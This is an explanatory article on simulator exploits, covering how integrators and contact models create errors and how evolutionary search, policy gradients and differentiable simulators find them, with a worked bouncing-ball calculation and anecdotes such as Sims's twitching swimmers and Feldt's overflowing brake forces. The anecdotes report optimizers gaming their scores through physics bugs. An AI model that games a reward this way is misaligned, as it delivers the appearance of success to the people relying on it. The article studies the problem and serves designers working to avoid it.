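# Which simulator exploits are found by evolution, policy gradients and differentiable physics

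## What is a simulator exploit, and what does each search method use?

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move under forces. Engineers use simulators to design robots and controllers because a program can run far more trials than a laboratory can. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, wrote that a single evolutionary run typically takes hundreds of thousands of trials. An optimizer proposes a candidate, the simulator runs it from start to finish (one such run is a rollout), and a score measures how well the candidate did. A simulator exploit is a behaviour or design that scores well because the simulator departs from the physics its makers meant it to represent.

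Optimizers for simulated bodies fall into three broad families. Evolutionary search varies candidates at random and keeps those that score best in simulation. Policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning, adjust a controller using noisy trial actions and their rewards. Gradient-based optimization through a differentiable simulator uses derivatives that the simulator returns. All three can encounter errors in the same simulator, but they use different information from it, and researchers usually let them vary different things. Either could explain a difference in the exploits they find.

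### How a simulator advances a body

The simulator stores a state, which holds the position and velocity of every body, and advances it by a short fixed interval, the time step. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable simulators, describe a simulation as one map applied over and over. With the motor commands written separately, the map is

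$$s_{t+1} = \Phi(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, $a_t$ is the action (the motor forces or torques during that step), and $\Phi$ stands for everything the program does in one step. A rollout of $T$ steps applies $\Phi$ $T$ times. The steps are short: Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, give 4 milliseconds for the robot benchmark RoboTwin and 2 milliseconds for two others, LIBERO and RoboCasa.

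Inside $\Phi$ sits the integrator, the rule that computes the next positions and velocities from the present ones. According to Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, most simulators use the symplectic Euler rule, also known as semi-implicit Euler:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + h\,\dot v_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + h\,v_{t+1}.$$

Here $x$ is position, $v$ is velocity, $h$ is the time step and $\dot v_t$ is the acceleration from the forces. The velocity changes first, and the body then moves at the new velocity for the whole step. The *Numerical Methods Primer* in the manual for DART, an open-source simulator, gives the same order, with contact impulses applied between the two updates.

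This rule introduces a small error even in the simplest motion. With 4 ms steps, a ball falling from rest drops 4.925 m in one second, whereas the exact formula gives 4.905 m. Shorter steps reduce the error but require more computation. According to DART, long steps can also cause instability with stiff springs, damping and high-gain controllers.

Other integrators are implicit. They define the next state by an equation that must hold at the end of the step, and a numerical solver searches for a state that satisfies it. Shu and colleagues point out that the solver runs for a finite and usually small number of iterations. The state it returns may therefore not satisfy the simulator's own equation, and this error is separate from any inaccuracy in how the equation describes the world.

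### Penalty, hard-constraint and barrier contact

Most of the modelling choices concern contact. Real surfaces repel each other through forces between atoms, which act at a scale far too fine to simulate for a whole robot. Practical contact models reproduce only the visible effects, which Beker and colleagues reduce to two: surfaces do not pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy.

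Penalty contact lets bodies overlap and pushes them apart with a spring-like force. In its simplest form the force is $f = kd$, where $d$ is the depth of the overlap and $k$ is the stiffness of the spring. A 1 kg block on a floor with $k = 10{,}000$ newtons per metre comes to rest about 1 mm inside the floor. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on robot collisions, says the method gains computational efficiency but allows non-physical penetration. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of simulated robot hands, adds that somebody chose the resting depth, since it equals the load times the softness of the contact. A larger $k$ reduces the overlap but makes the contact stiff, meaning that the force changes very steeply over a small change in position. A puck moving at 5 m/s covers 2 cm in a 4 ms step, so it can be clear of a wall at the end of one step and deep inside it at the end of the next,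 where a stiff spring produces a very large force.

Hard-constraint models forbid overlap outright. They impose the condition

$$0 \le \phi \;\perp\; \lambda \ge 0,$$

in which $\phi$ is the gap between two surfaces, $\lambda$ is the impulse that pushes them apart (force times duration), and the sign $\perp$ means that at least one of the two is zero. Separated bodies exert no push on each other, and a push requires contact. The program can impose this only at the ends of steps, so some overlap still occurs, and a further rule has to remove it. Removing an overlap of depth $d$ within one step takes a speed of $d/h$. For 21.5 mm and a 4 ms step that is 5.4 m/s, which is why many simulators remove only a fraction at a time. With the fraction at one half, the overlap halves at every step.

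Many simulators also relax the friction law because the exact problem is hard to solve. Beker and colleagues show that one common relaxation makes a sliding body lift off the surface. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, contact in the same family of models acts across a gap equal to the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. For a body sliding at 1 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 4 ms time step, the gap is 2 mm.

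Barrier contact adds a repulsive energy that grows without limit as the gap between surfaces closes, so the force sets in slightly before they touch. Incremental Potential Contact, a barrier method that Shu and colleagues describe, also checks each body's path within the step and shortens any move that would cross a surface, so bodies never overlap. But the steep barrier can make the equations difficult to solve.

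*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compared commonly used contact models and solvers and found that some can severely widen the reality gap, the difference between performance in simulation and on hardware.

An error of this kind is an exploit only if it helps the controller score better. Zhou and colleagues traced an episode in which a robot controller placed a can inside a basket and let go. The physics engine, PhysX, reported an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, although the two did not touch, and removed the supposed overlap within one step. The can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, the can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The same error would have improved the controller's score if the task had been to throw the can as far as possible.

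### Exploits, lawful surprises and badly chosen scores

Suppose a designer wants a simulated arm to push a puck onto a target at the far end of a table. Three unexpected results are easy to confuse.

- **Simulator exploit.** The arm drives its fingertip so fast that the finger overlaps the puck by a centimetre at the end of a step. The contact rule ejects the puck at several times the finger's speed, and it reaches a target that no real push of that arm could reach.
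- **Lawful surprise.** The arm banks the puck off the table's side rail. The designer had not thought of it, but a real puck would take the same path.
- **Badly chosen score.** The score records the puck's smallest distance from the target at any moment of the rollout. The arm shoots the puck across the target and off the table for full marks, although the designer wanted it to stay there.

The bank shot and the overshoot both obey the intended physics. The overshoot's problem is a flawed score, and it would earn the same reward in a perfect simulator, but the ejected puck loses its advantage once the contact is simulated accurately. In practice it helps to ask separately whether the behaviour would score as well under correct physics and whether the designer would be content with it if it did. A case can fail both tests. The first question also has intermediate answers, because almost every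 simulated motion depends partly on numerical error. Whether a behaviour counts as an exploit depends on how much of its score disappears when that error is removed.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction in sorting 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and artificial organisms. One group covers misspecified fitness functions (fitness is the field's word for a score), another covers results that exceeded the experimenter's expectations, and a third, "unintended debugging", covers cases in which evolution used an unknown bug. The last group is broader than simulator exploits because it includes any software or hardware fault. The organizers chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection shows that such cases occur but not how often.

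A simulator exploit takes advantage of a gap between the mechanics a designer has in mind and what the program computes. The designer assumes that solid bodies keep each other out, collisions do not create energy, and friction opposes sliding. In the program, these hold only as far as its time step, contact rule, solver and arithmetic allow. An optimizer interacts only with the program, so whatever $\Phi$ does with a one-centimetre overlap counts toward the score exactly as gravity does. A designer who checks the task for loopholes at the level of mechanics will, with some luck, find the bank shot, but will not find the ejected puck, because nothing in mechanics corresponds to it. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) summarizes the experience of evolutionary robotics in similar terms: evolution in simulation usually fits a robot closely to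 the simulator, and that fit extends to whatever the simulator gets wrong about the real world.

### Search from scores alone

Let $\theta$ be the list of numbers that describes a candidate and $J(\theta)$ the score of its rollout. Evolutionary search copies a candidate, changes the copy at random and selects by score. With one parent and one offspring, an update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta' \ \text{ if } \ J(\theta') > J(\theta),$$

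where $\theta'$ is the changed copy, $\varepsilon$ is a vector of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. Larger populations keep the best few of many candidates. The simulator supplies one number per rollout and nothing about what happened on the way. In the version above even the size of the number is irrelevant, since only the comparison counts: a candidate that wins by a hair replaces its parent as surely as one that wins a hundredfold.

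Evolution needs no derivatives, so a random change can add a limb or rewire a controller, not just shift a number slightly. Researchers therefore use it to vary both bodies and controllers, often together, as in the evolved creatures of artificial life. The algorithm makes random changes when it copies a candidate between rollouts, so the rollout itself can be deterministic.

Evolution strategies, in the sense now common in machine learning, keep the random changes to $\theta$ but replace selection with an estimated gradient:

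$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i .$$

The algorithm runs $N$ rollouts, each with its own random change $\varepsilon_i$ to $\theta$, and sums the changes weighted by their scores. This moves $\theta$ in the direction of the changes that scored well, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. The size of each score matters here, so one extremely high score can dominate the sum. The method falls between evolutionary search and policy gradients because it uses one score per rollout, as evolution does, but follows a gradient, as policy gradients do.

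The slope belongs to an averaged score. On average, the update follows the gradient of

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}$ is the mean over all random changes. Replacing a score by its average over random perturbations is known as randomized smoothing. If $J$ jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, $J_\sigma$ rises along a smooth S-shaped curve whose slope at the threshold is about $0.4/\sigma$. A narrow peak suffers more. Averaged over noise ten times as wide as itself, a flat-topped peak keeps about 4 per cent of its height.

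*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes how this smoothing affects physical tasks. Small local optima fade, and flat regions acquire a slope because some of the perturbed samples land outside them. A solution next to a sharp drop in score loses value because some samples land past the drop. In the paper's example, a ball transfers more momentum to a pivoting bar by striking closer to its edge, but the perturbed ball sometimes misses. For the same reason, an exploit that needs exact values should fade, while one that works over a wide range of values should survive. Shu and colleagues note that smoothing the final score, the individual time step or the collision test generally gives different optimization problems.

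### Search from states, noisy actions and rewards

A policy gradient smooths over actions. The usual object of the search is a controller, or policy, $\pi_\theta$, which turns the present state into an action, while the body stays as the designer built it. During training the algorithm adds fresh noise at every time step, so that $a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t) + w_t$, where the entries of $w_t$ are normal random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. It records the states, the noise and the rewards. In the form that Suh and colleagues give, rewritten for a score to maximize, one update is

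$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i-b}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[D_\theta \pi_\theta(s_t^i)\big]^{\top} w_t^i .$$

$R_i$ is the sum of rewards in rollout $i$. The baseline $b$ is a reference value, such as the reward of a rollout without noise, that makes the estimate less erratic. $D_\theta\pi_\theta$ is the matrix of derivatives of the controller's output with respect to its parameters, and $\top$ marks its transpose. The update shifts the controller toward the noisy actions taken in rollouts that did better than the baseline and away from those taken in rollouts that did worse. The formula uses derivatives of the controller, usually a neural network, but not of the simulator, so it still works when the simulator has jumps.

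Policy gradients and evolution strategies both use zeroth-order estimators, meaning estimates built only from sampled scores. The two estimators are the same when $\theta$ is a fixed sequence of actions, with no feedback from the state. Adding noise to the actions is then adding noise to the parameters, and (with $b$ at zero) the policy-gradient formula becomes the one for evolution strategies. They differ when the controller reacts to the state. Evolution strategies then use one altered controller for a whole rollout, whereas a policy gradient keeps the controller the same and adds new noise to its actions every few milliseconds. A trick that depends on an exact sequence of contacts should be easier to repeat with parameter noise, although this is an inference from the formulas and experiments may not confirm it.

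### Search from derivatives

A differentiable simulator returns, besides the outcome, the derivative of the outcome with respect to whatever the user wants to optimize. When the score depends only on the final state $s_T$, the chain rule, which Shu and colleagues apply step by step along the rollout, gives the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(\frac{dJ}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_T}\,G_T, \qquad G_{t+1} = A_t G_t + B_t, \quad G_0 = 0 .$$

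$B_t$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in $\theta$ alters the state at the end of step $t$ when the state at the start of the step is held fixed. $A_t$ does the same for a small change in the state at the start of the step, including the controller's response to it. $G_t$ describes the total effect of a small change in $\theta$ on the state $s_t$. It starts at zero because the starting state does not depend on $\theta$, and each step carries the earlier effect forward and adds its own. In practice, the program works backward from the score. One backward sweep takes about as much computation as a small number of simulations, however many parameters there are, but it needs access to the states of the whole rollout.

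This efficiency is useful for problems with very many parameters, such as a long action sequence, the weights of a controller, or a material property that varies from point to point in a soft body. The parameters have to vary continuously, so derivatives can be used to adjust the length of a limb but not the number of limbs.

Some simulators differentiate the computation they execute. Shu and colleagues describe the resulting derivative as "exact for the executed program, not for the physics". It can lead an optimizer toward a numerical error as readily as toward a better gait if small changes in that direction raise the score. Other engines differentiate the equation the solver is meant to satisfy, or a smoother contact model than the one that produced the motion, so the optimizer may get its score from one model and its gradient from another.

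The basic update contains no randomness beyond the choice of starting point. To smooth the score, researchers can add noise to the actions and average the derivatives over many rollouts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta R(\theta, w^i),$$

where $w^i$ is all the noise in rollout $i$, $R(\theta, w^i)$ the resulting sum of rewards, and $\nabla_\theta$ its gradient with respect to $\theta$. This is a first-order estimator. For smooth dynamics it has the same average as the zeroth-order estimator and often scatters much less from sample to sample, but where contact makes the score jump it can be biased.

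## How does one faulty bounce look to each method?

A single bounce is enough to show how the methods differ. The optimizer chooses a ball's starting height, and the score is the ball's speed as it leaves the floor. This example is a calculation, not an experiment, and uses numbers that make the error large and easy to check by hand.

The ball moves straight down at 10 m/s, without gravity, onto a penalty-contact floor that acts as an undamped spring. The spring's stiffness divided by the ball's mass, $k/m$, is 30,000 per second squared. The integrator is semi-implicit Euler with a time step $h$ of 0.01 s, so the ball covers 10 cm per step. A real ball on such a spring would sink 5.8 cm, touch the floor for 18 ms and leave at 10 m/s from any starting height, because an undamped spring returns all the energy it stores.

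### One push or two

The program applies the spring force only if the ball is below the surface at the start of a step, and it holds that force constant for the whole step. To send the ball back at 10 m/s, the spring must change its velocity by 20 m/s in total. A ball that starts at 91 cm is 9 cm deep after ten steps. The acceleration is then 30,000 × 0.09 = 2,700 m/s², which changes the velocity by 27 m/s in one step, so the ball leaves at 17 m/s.

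| Start height | Depth when first detected | Velocity after first push | Height after that step | Velocity after second push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 cm | 1 cm | −7 m/s | −8 cm | 17 m/s |
| 97.5 cm | 2.5 cm | −2.5 m/s | −5 cm | 12.5 m/s |
| 95 cm | 5 cm | 5 m/s | 0 cm | no second push |
| 92.5 cm | 7.5 cm | 12.5 m/s | 5 cm | no second push |
| 91 cm | 9 cm | 17 m/s | 8 cm | no second push |

For the general case, let $p$ be the depth at the first detected overlap as a fraction of 10 cm, and measure heights in units of 10 cm and velocities in units of 10 m/s. The strength of a push depends on $a = kh^2/m$, which is 3 here. The first push changes the velocity from $-1$ to $-1+3p$, and the ball moves to height $-p + (-1+3p) = 2p-1$. If $p$ is at least one half, it has left the floor. Otherwise it is still $1-2p$ deep, and a second push adds $3(1-2p)$, which makes the velocity $2-3p$ and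 the height $1-p$. The rebound speed divided by the arrival speed is therefore

$$r(p) = \begin{cases} 2-3p, & 0 \le p \le \tfrac12,\\ 3p-1, & \tfrac12 \le p \le 1. \end{cases}$$

The rebound speed ranges from 5 m/s at $p = 1/2$ to 20 m/s at either end, and it is correct only at $p = 1/3$ and $p = 2/3$. If every $p$ is equally likely, its mean is 12.5 m/s and the mean energy is 1.75 times the original.

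At the peak, the ball travels 10 cm into the spring at full speed before the program applies any force. Per kilogram of ball, the compressed spring then stores 150 joules, while the ball still has its original 50 joules of kinetic energy. The ball leaves with all 200 joules per kilogram, so it moves at 20 m/s.

### Selection and derivatives

The score zigzags as the starting height increases, with a peak every 10 cm (at 90 cm, 100 cm and so on) and a valley halfway between. Suppose an evolutionary search begins with 50 starting heights chosen at random over a range of several metres. The best of them scores 19.7 m/s on average. If the simulation is deterministic, the same height always gives the same score, so selection keeps the best height and small random changes bring its score closer to 20 m/s.

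The derivative of the rebound speed with respect to starting height has a magnitude of 300 m/s per metre almost everywhere, whereas the true derivative is zero. A gradient-based optimizer follows this derivative to the nearest peak, at most 5 cm from where it started. The derivative is positive at 97 cm, so an optimizer starting there moves up to 100 cm, while one starting at 92 cm, where the derivative is negative, moves down to 90 cm. The optimizer does not settle at the peak, because the slope keeps its full magnitude up to that point and then changes sign. With a learning rate that moves the starting height by 3 mm per update, it jumps back and forth across the peak, with rebound speeds above 19 m/s.

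On this floor, exact selection and exact derivatives find the same exploit. But if a fault elsewhere on the floor gave 30 m/s, random changes could reach it from any distance, while the derivative would still point to the nearby peak.

### What noise hides and what it leaves

Adding random noise to the starting height replaces the zigzag with its average. The result depends on how large the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$, is relative to the 10 cm between peaks.

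| Noise in starting height, $\sigma$ | Best average rebound speed |
|---|---|
| none | 20.0 m/s |
| 1 mm | 19.8 m/s |
| 1 cm | 17.6 m/s |
| 2 cm | 15.3 m/s |
| 5 cm | 12.5 m/s |

With 5 cm of noise, the peaks are only 0.04 m/s above the mean, and with noise much wider than 10 cm, no starting height is measurably better than another. But the average speed is still 12.5 m/s, compared with 10 m/s in real physics. Suppose the ball bounces between two such floors and fresh noise makes every $p$ equally likely at each bounce. Its mean energy then grows by a factor of 1.75 per bounce, or about 270 over ten bounces. A few very lucky balls account for much of that mean, but a typical ball also gains about 17 per cent in speed per bounce. There is therefore still an incentive to bounce more often if the optimizer can change the number of bounces.

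Evolution strategies and policy gradients both follow this averaged score when the only choice is a starting height. In a longer task, the action noise of a policy gradient accumulates. If a controller steers the ball in flight and training adds a random 5 cm/s to the ball's velocity at every step, its position after one second has a standard deviation of about 29 cm, which would hide the peaks. But a controller that measures the ball's height could correct most of this drift just before contact, and the noise of the last step alone moves the ball by only half a millimetre. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on the noise that the controller can no longer correct.

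The spring force grows from zero without a jump, so the average of the derivatives over the same noise converges to the right answer, as Suh and colleagues prove for such dynamics. With wide noise, about half the samples are $+300$ m/s per metre and half are $-300$, so they cancel, but slowly. An average of 100 samples still has a typical error of 30 m/s per metre. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, an estimate that uses only scores, with the mean score as its baseline, has a typical error of about 4 m/s per metre with the same number of samples.

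Noisy evaluation should affect evolution in the same way. If the algorithm scores each candidate by its average over many noisy rollouts, selection compares points on the smoothed curve, and a start at 100 cm loses its advantage over one at 95 cm. This is an inference from the definition of the smoothed score, since Suh and colleagues compared gradient estimators and did not test evolution. The effect requires enough rollouts per candidate, because an algorithm that scores a candidate once and stores the result can keep a lucky score of 19.8 m/s that the candidate will not repeat.

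### How large can the error be?

The same reasoning gives a limit for other step sizes. Let $y$ be the ball's height in units of one step's travel and $w$ its velocity in units of the arrival speed. While the ball overlaps the floor, each step computes

$$w' = w - a y, \qquad y' = y + w'.$$

Substitution shows that the quantity

$$Q = w^2 - a\,y\,w + a\,y^2$$

has the same value before and after the step. The true energy corresponds to $w^2 + a y^2$, so the integrator conserves a slightly altered energy. *High precision applications of lattice gauge theories* (2017), a work on particle physics, notes that every symplectic integrator has such a constant of motion and calls it the shadow Hamiltonian.

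At the first detected overlap $y = -p$ and $w = -1$, which gives $Q = 1 - a\,p(1-p)$. When the ball has left, its velocity is $r$ and its height is some fraction $q$ of $r$, because one step earlier it was still below the surface. This gives $Q = r^2\,[1 - a\,q(1-q)]$. Setting the two equal,

$$r^2 = \frac{1 - a\,p(1-p)}{1 - a\,q(1-q)}.$$

Since $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ both lie between 0 and $1/4$, it follows for $a$ below 4 that

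$$1 - \frac a4 \;\le\; r^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 - a/4}.$$

For $a = 3$ the limits are $1/4$ and 4, and the ball in the example reaches both. The formula does not include the arrival speed, so a faster ball has the same range of speed ratios, though its peaks are further apart.

| Time step | $a$ | Rebound speed guaranteed to lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 3 | 5 and 20 m/s |
| 5 ms | 0.75 | 9.0 and 11.1 m/s |
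| 2 ms | 0.12 | 9.85 and 10.15 m/s |
| 1 ms | 0.03 | 9.96 and 10.04 m/s |

The condition that $a$ stay below 4 is also the condition for a stable simulation of the spring. *Explicit Time Mimetic Discretiztions Of Wave Equations* (2020) shows that requiring the conserved quantity of a discretized oscillator to be positive gives the standard limit on the time step, which is 11.5 ms for this floor. In *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (2017), velocity Verlet, a related integrator with the same limit, had a relative error of about $5\times10^{17}$ after ten oscillations at about 1.6 times the limit. A designer would notice an error that large at once, but a 10 ms step is within the limit, and a single bounce at 17 m/s looks unremarkable. The same work finds that keeping errors below 10 per cent over ten oscillations requires a step no longer than about 1/32 of the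 period, which is 1.1 ms for this spring.

With a 1 ms time step, the bound limits the error in rebound speed to 0.4 per cent, and simulating the bounce step by step gives speeds from 9.985 to 10.015 m/s. The average gain per bounce falls to about one part in a million, which removes the reason to bounce more often. The derivative improves less, and its size is still 3.5 m/s per metre for 88 per cent of starting heights and 27 m/s per metre for the rest. For small steps, the error in speed shrinks roughly with the square of the time step, but the error in the derivative shrinks only in proportion to the time step. A gradient-based optimizer would still move to the nearest peak, now at most 1 cm away, but would gain almost nothing.

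### Other integrators and other floors

Changing the integrator can change which methods find the fault. Explicit Euler moves the ball at its old velocity and computes the push from its old position. With the same floor and 10 ms step, the ball then leaves at 80 m/s from every starting height, so changing the height or adding noise to it doesn't affect the gain. The derivative with respect to height is zero, as in real physics, although the score is eight times too high.

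Damping does not necessarily help either. Suppose the floor also resists the ball's motion with a force per unit mass equal to 50 per second times the ball's velocity. A real ball would leave at 6.3 m/s. In the program, with semi-implicit Euler and the 10 ms step, a ball first detected 10 cm deep gains 30 m/s from the spring and another 5 m/s from the damper, and leaves at 25 m/s. The damper acts only on the incoming motion, so it never slows the ball on its way out. Damping also makes the score jump between neighbouring starts, so the averaged derivative may be wrong even with unlimited samples.

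*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published parallel. A point mass moved at 1 m/s, without gravity, onto either a damped spring floor or an ideal elastic floor, which reverses the velocity once the program finds an overlap. The loss was the distance between the mass's final height and a target. Smaller time steps reduced the gradient error on the spring floor, but on the elastic floor the gradient kept the wrong sign at every step size. The team also threw simple shapes onto a surface in MuJoCo XLA, a version of a widely used robot simulator, and found that the loss oscillated rapidly with the initial velocity at the default 2 ms step.

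In the example, an elastic floor returns the ball at exactly 10 m/s from every height, so an optimizer rewarded for rebound speed has nothing to exploit. If the score is instead the ball's height after a fixed time, the computed gradient usually has the wrong sign. A real ball that starts 1 cm higher hits the floor later and ends 1 cm lower. In the program, two balls that start 1 cm apart usually reverse at the same step, so the higher one also ends 1 cm higher. *Fast and Feature-Complete Differentiable Physics for Articulated Rigid Bodies with Contact* (2021) gives the same explanation: the closer an object is to the collision site when the step begins, the closer it is when the step ends. Each time the starting height passes a multiple of 10 cm, the reversal moves to the next step and the final height drops by 20 cm. Shorter steps make these drops smaller and more frequent but don't change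 the slope between drops. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) reports similar errors for spheres that land without bouncing.

One remedy is to estimate the moment of impact within the step and reverse the ball there. For a ball moving head-on at constant speed, dividing the overlap by the closing speed gives the exact moment. This estimate fails when curved bodies meet at an angle or spin. Dutta and Dey (2026) showed this in *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation* with a simulated pinball flipper that had to send a ball to a target. With a 10 ms step and an estimate that ignored the flipper's spin, gradient descent missed by 18 cm after 3,000 iterations. Including the spin reduced the miss to 2.8 cm. With the exact time of impact and its exact derivative, the optimizer recovered the correct control in 76 iterations.

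## What have evolved creatures exploited?

Evolution could change far more in the best-known evolved creatures than the optimizer could in the bounce calculation, where only the starting height varied. For *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims bred populations of several hundred simulated animals made of blocks. He tested each one on a task such as swimming or jumping, and his program copied, combined and mutated the genes of the most successful. The genes specified the number, size and arrangement of the blocks, the joints between them, and the neural network that moved the joints. A separate video shows what Sims calls bloopers, which are outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

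Most of the details come from a paper by Lehman and colleagues. Sims and the people behind most of the other cases it describes co-wrote it, so the accounts are largely first-hand, though some appeared two decades after the experiments.

### Swimmers that twitched

Sims scored swimmers by their speed through simulated water. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when body parts moved fast. Some creatures exploited these errors by quickly twitching small body parts, which moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

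The anecdote includes no equations, but the arithmetic of Euler integration suggests why quick, small parts would help. Suppose a part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency $\omega$ ($2\pi$ times the number of swings per second), and the program uses explicit Euler with time step $h$. Each step then multiplies the energy of the swing by

$$1 + (\omega h)^2 .$$

With a 10 ms time step, a simulated part that swings once a second gains 0.4 per cent in energy at each step, and one that swings five times a second gains about 10 per cent, whereas a real part would gain none.

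Drag can have a similar effect. If the drag force on a part of mass $m$ is $c$ times its velocity, one Euler step of length $h$ multiplies that velocity by $1 - ch/m$. The simulated part therefore reverses direction when $ch/m$ is greater than 1 and speeds up at every step when $ch/m$ is greater than 2, whereas real drag would only slow it down. Drag in Sims's water was proportional to surface area, while mass grows with volume. Halving all the dimensions of a block therefore doubles $ch/m$, so small parts reach these limits first.

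Sims's published creatures came from a better simulator. Its Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integrator made an extra evaluation at each step to estimate the error, and adjusted the step length accordingly. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. With this rule, faster twitching leads to shorter steps, which removes most of the advantage.

### Blows that created momentum

The jumping creatures exploited a bug in collision detection and response. When a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Hayles writes that Sims's creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulated world defined conservation of momentum. Her account is second-hand and may describe the same bug.

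In real mechanics, no creature can propel itself just by hitting itself. The paddle pushes the trunk and the trunk pushes the paddle back equally hard, so the blow leaves the velocity of the centre of mass unchanged. If a program gives the trunk an impulse $J$ and the paddle only $J'$ in the opposite direction, the centre of mass gains a velocity of

$$\Delta v = \frac{J - J'}{M},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the whole creature. For a 5 kg creature, with $J$ at 10 newton-seconds and $J'$ at 9, the gain is 0.2 m/s per blow. Five blows a second would add 1 m/s every second.

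Sims generalized from such cases, warning that energy leaks and even round-off errors "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures" (quoted in Hayles).

### Robots whose size set the time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator adjusted the time step for each robot, using shorter steps for robots with many cells because it treated them as less stable. Selection favoured robots of only a few cells, which received long steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, the lowest cells of these robots sank into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

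The error had two parts. Overlap between steps supplied the energy, as it did for the bouncing ball, but the ball's designer had fixed the time step. Here the time step $h$ was a function of the number of cells $n$, so the simulator's map from one state to the next became

$$s_{t+1} = \Phi_{h(n)}(s_t, a_t).$$

A mutation that removed cells from the robot also lengthened the simulation's time step. As with the bouncing ball, a longer step can greatly increase the energy gained from an overlap.

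The team patched both parts of the error by increasing damping at ground contact, raising the minimum robot size, and adjusting the time step calculation to reduce ground penetration.

### Walls, overflow and stacked atoms

In the video game *NERO*, players trained simulated robots by evolving their controllers, but not their bodies. Players placed walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During the game's development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up the vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine *NERO* used. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

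In a 1997 experiment that also involved no creature, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. The solutions produced forces too large for the program to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does when 1 is added to 65,535. The program recorded no force and therefore no stress, although the real brakes would have destroyed the aircraft.

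An exploit doesn't need motion. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted. The search put every atom at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found low energies by violating another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a badly specified score. Under the definition used here, it is also a simulator exploit, because a correct model of carbon would not give these arrangements low energies.

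### Tall creatures that fall over

In one of the most repeated stories about Sims's creatures, evolution exploited a badly chosen score rather than a physics error. Sims wanted locomotion and scored walkers by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, but selection produced tall, rigid creatures that toppled. Some added a somersault to travel further. Toppling works under real physics too. If a uniform tower 20 m high falls over without its base slipping, its centre of mass moves 10 m sideways, which gives an average speed of 1 m/s over the ten seconds.

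His remedy was to let each creature collapse before scoring began, until its centre of mass stopped falling. This did not change the physics of the scored trial. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon simplified the remedy by measuring distance only after an eighth of the trial had passed.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he evolved jumpers in a different simulator. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some high scorers were motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some tall creatures now scored almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them move, he saw that they consisted of a heavy head on a long pole and kicked the foot of the pole upward as they fell head first, which correct physics also allows.

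### Off-the-shelf engines

Sims wrote his own simulator, but later researchers could use commercial or open-source physics engines. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes their 1999–2000 reimplementation of his system with MathEngine, a commercial engine. They usually used time steps of 0.05 s, five times as long as those in the bounce example.

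Despite attempts to limit the forces at the joints, creatures sometimes evolved movements that were too violent for the engine at that step length. Numerical errors accumulated until the solver failed to find a consistent set of joint forces. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions. The 0.05 s step alone makes this plausible. Controllers at the joints pulled each limb toward a desired angle, much like a damped spring. If the program computes an undamped spring's force once per step, as it did for the bouncing ball, a step of that length is stable only for springs that vibrate fewer than about 6.4 times a second.

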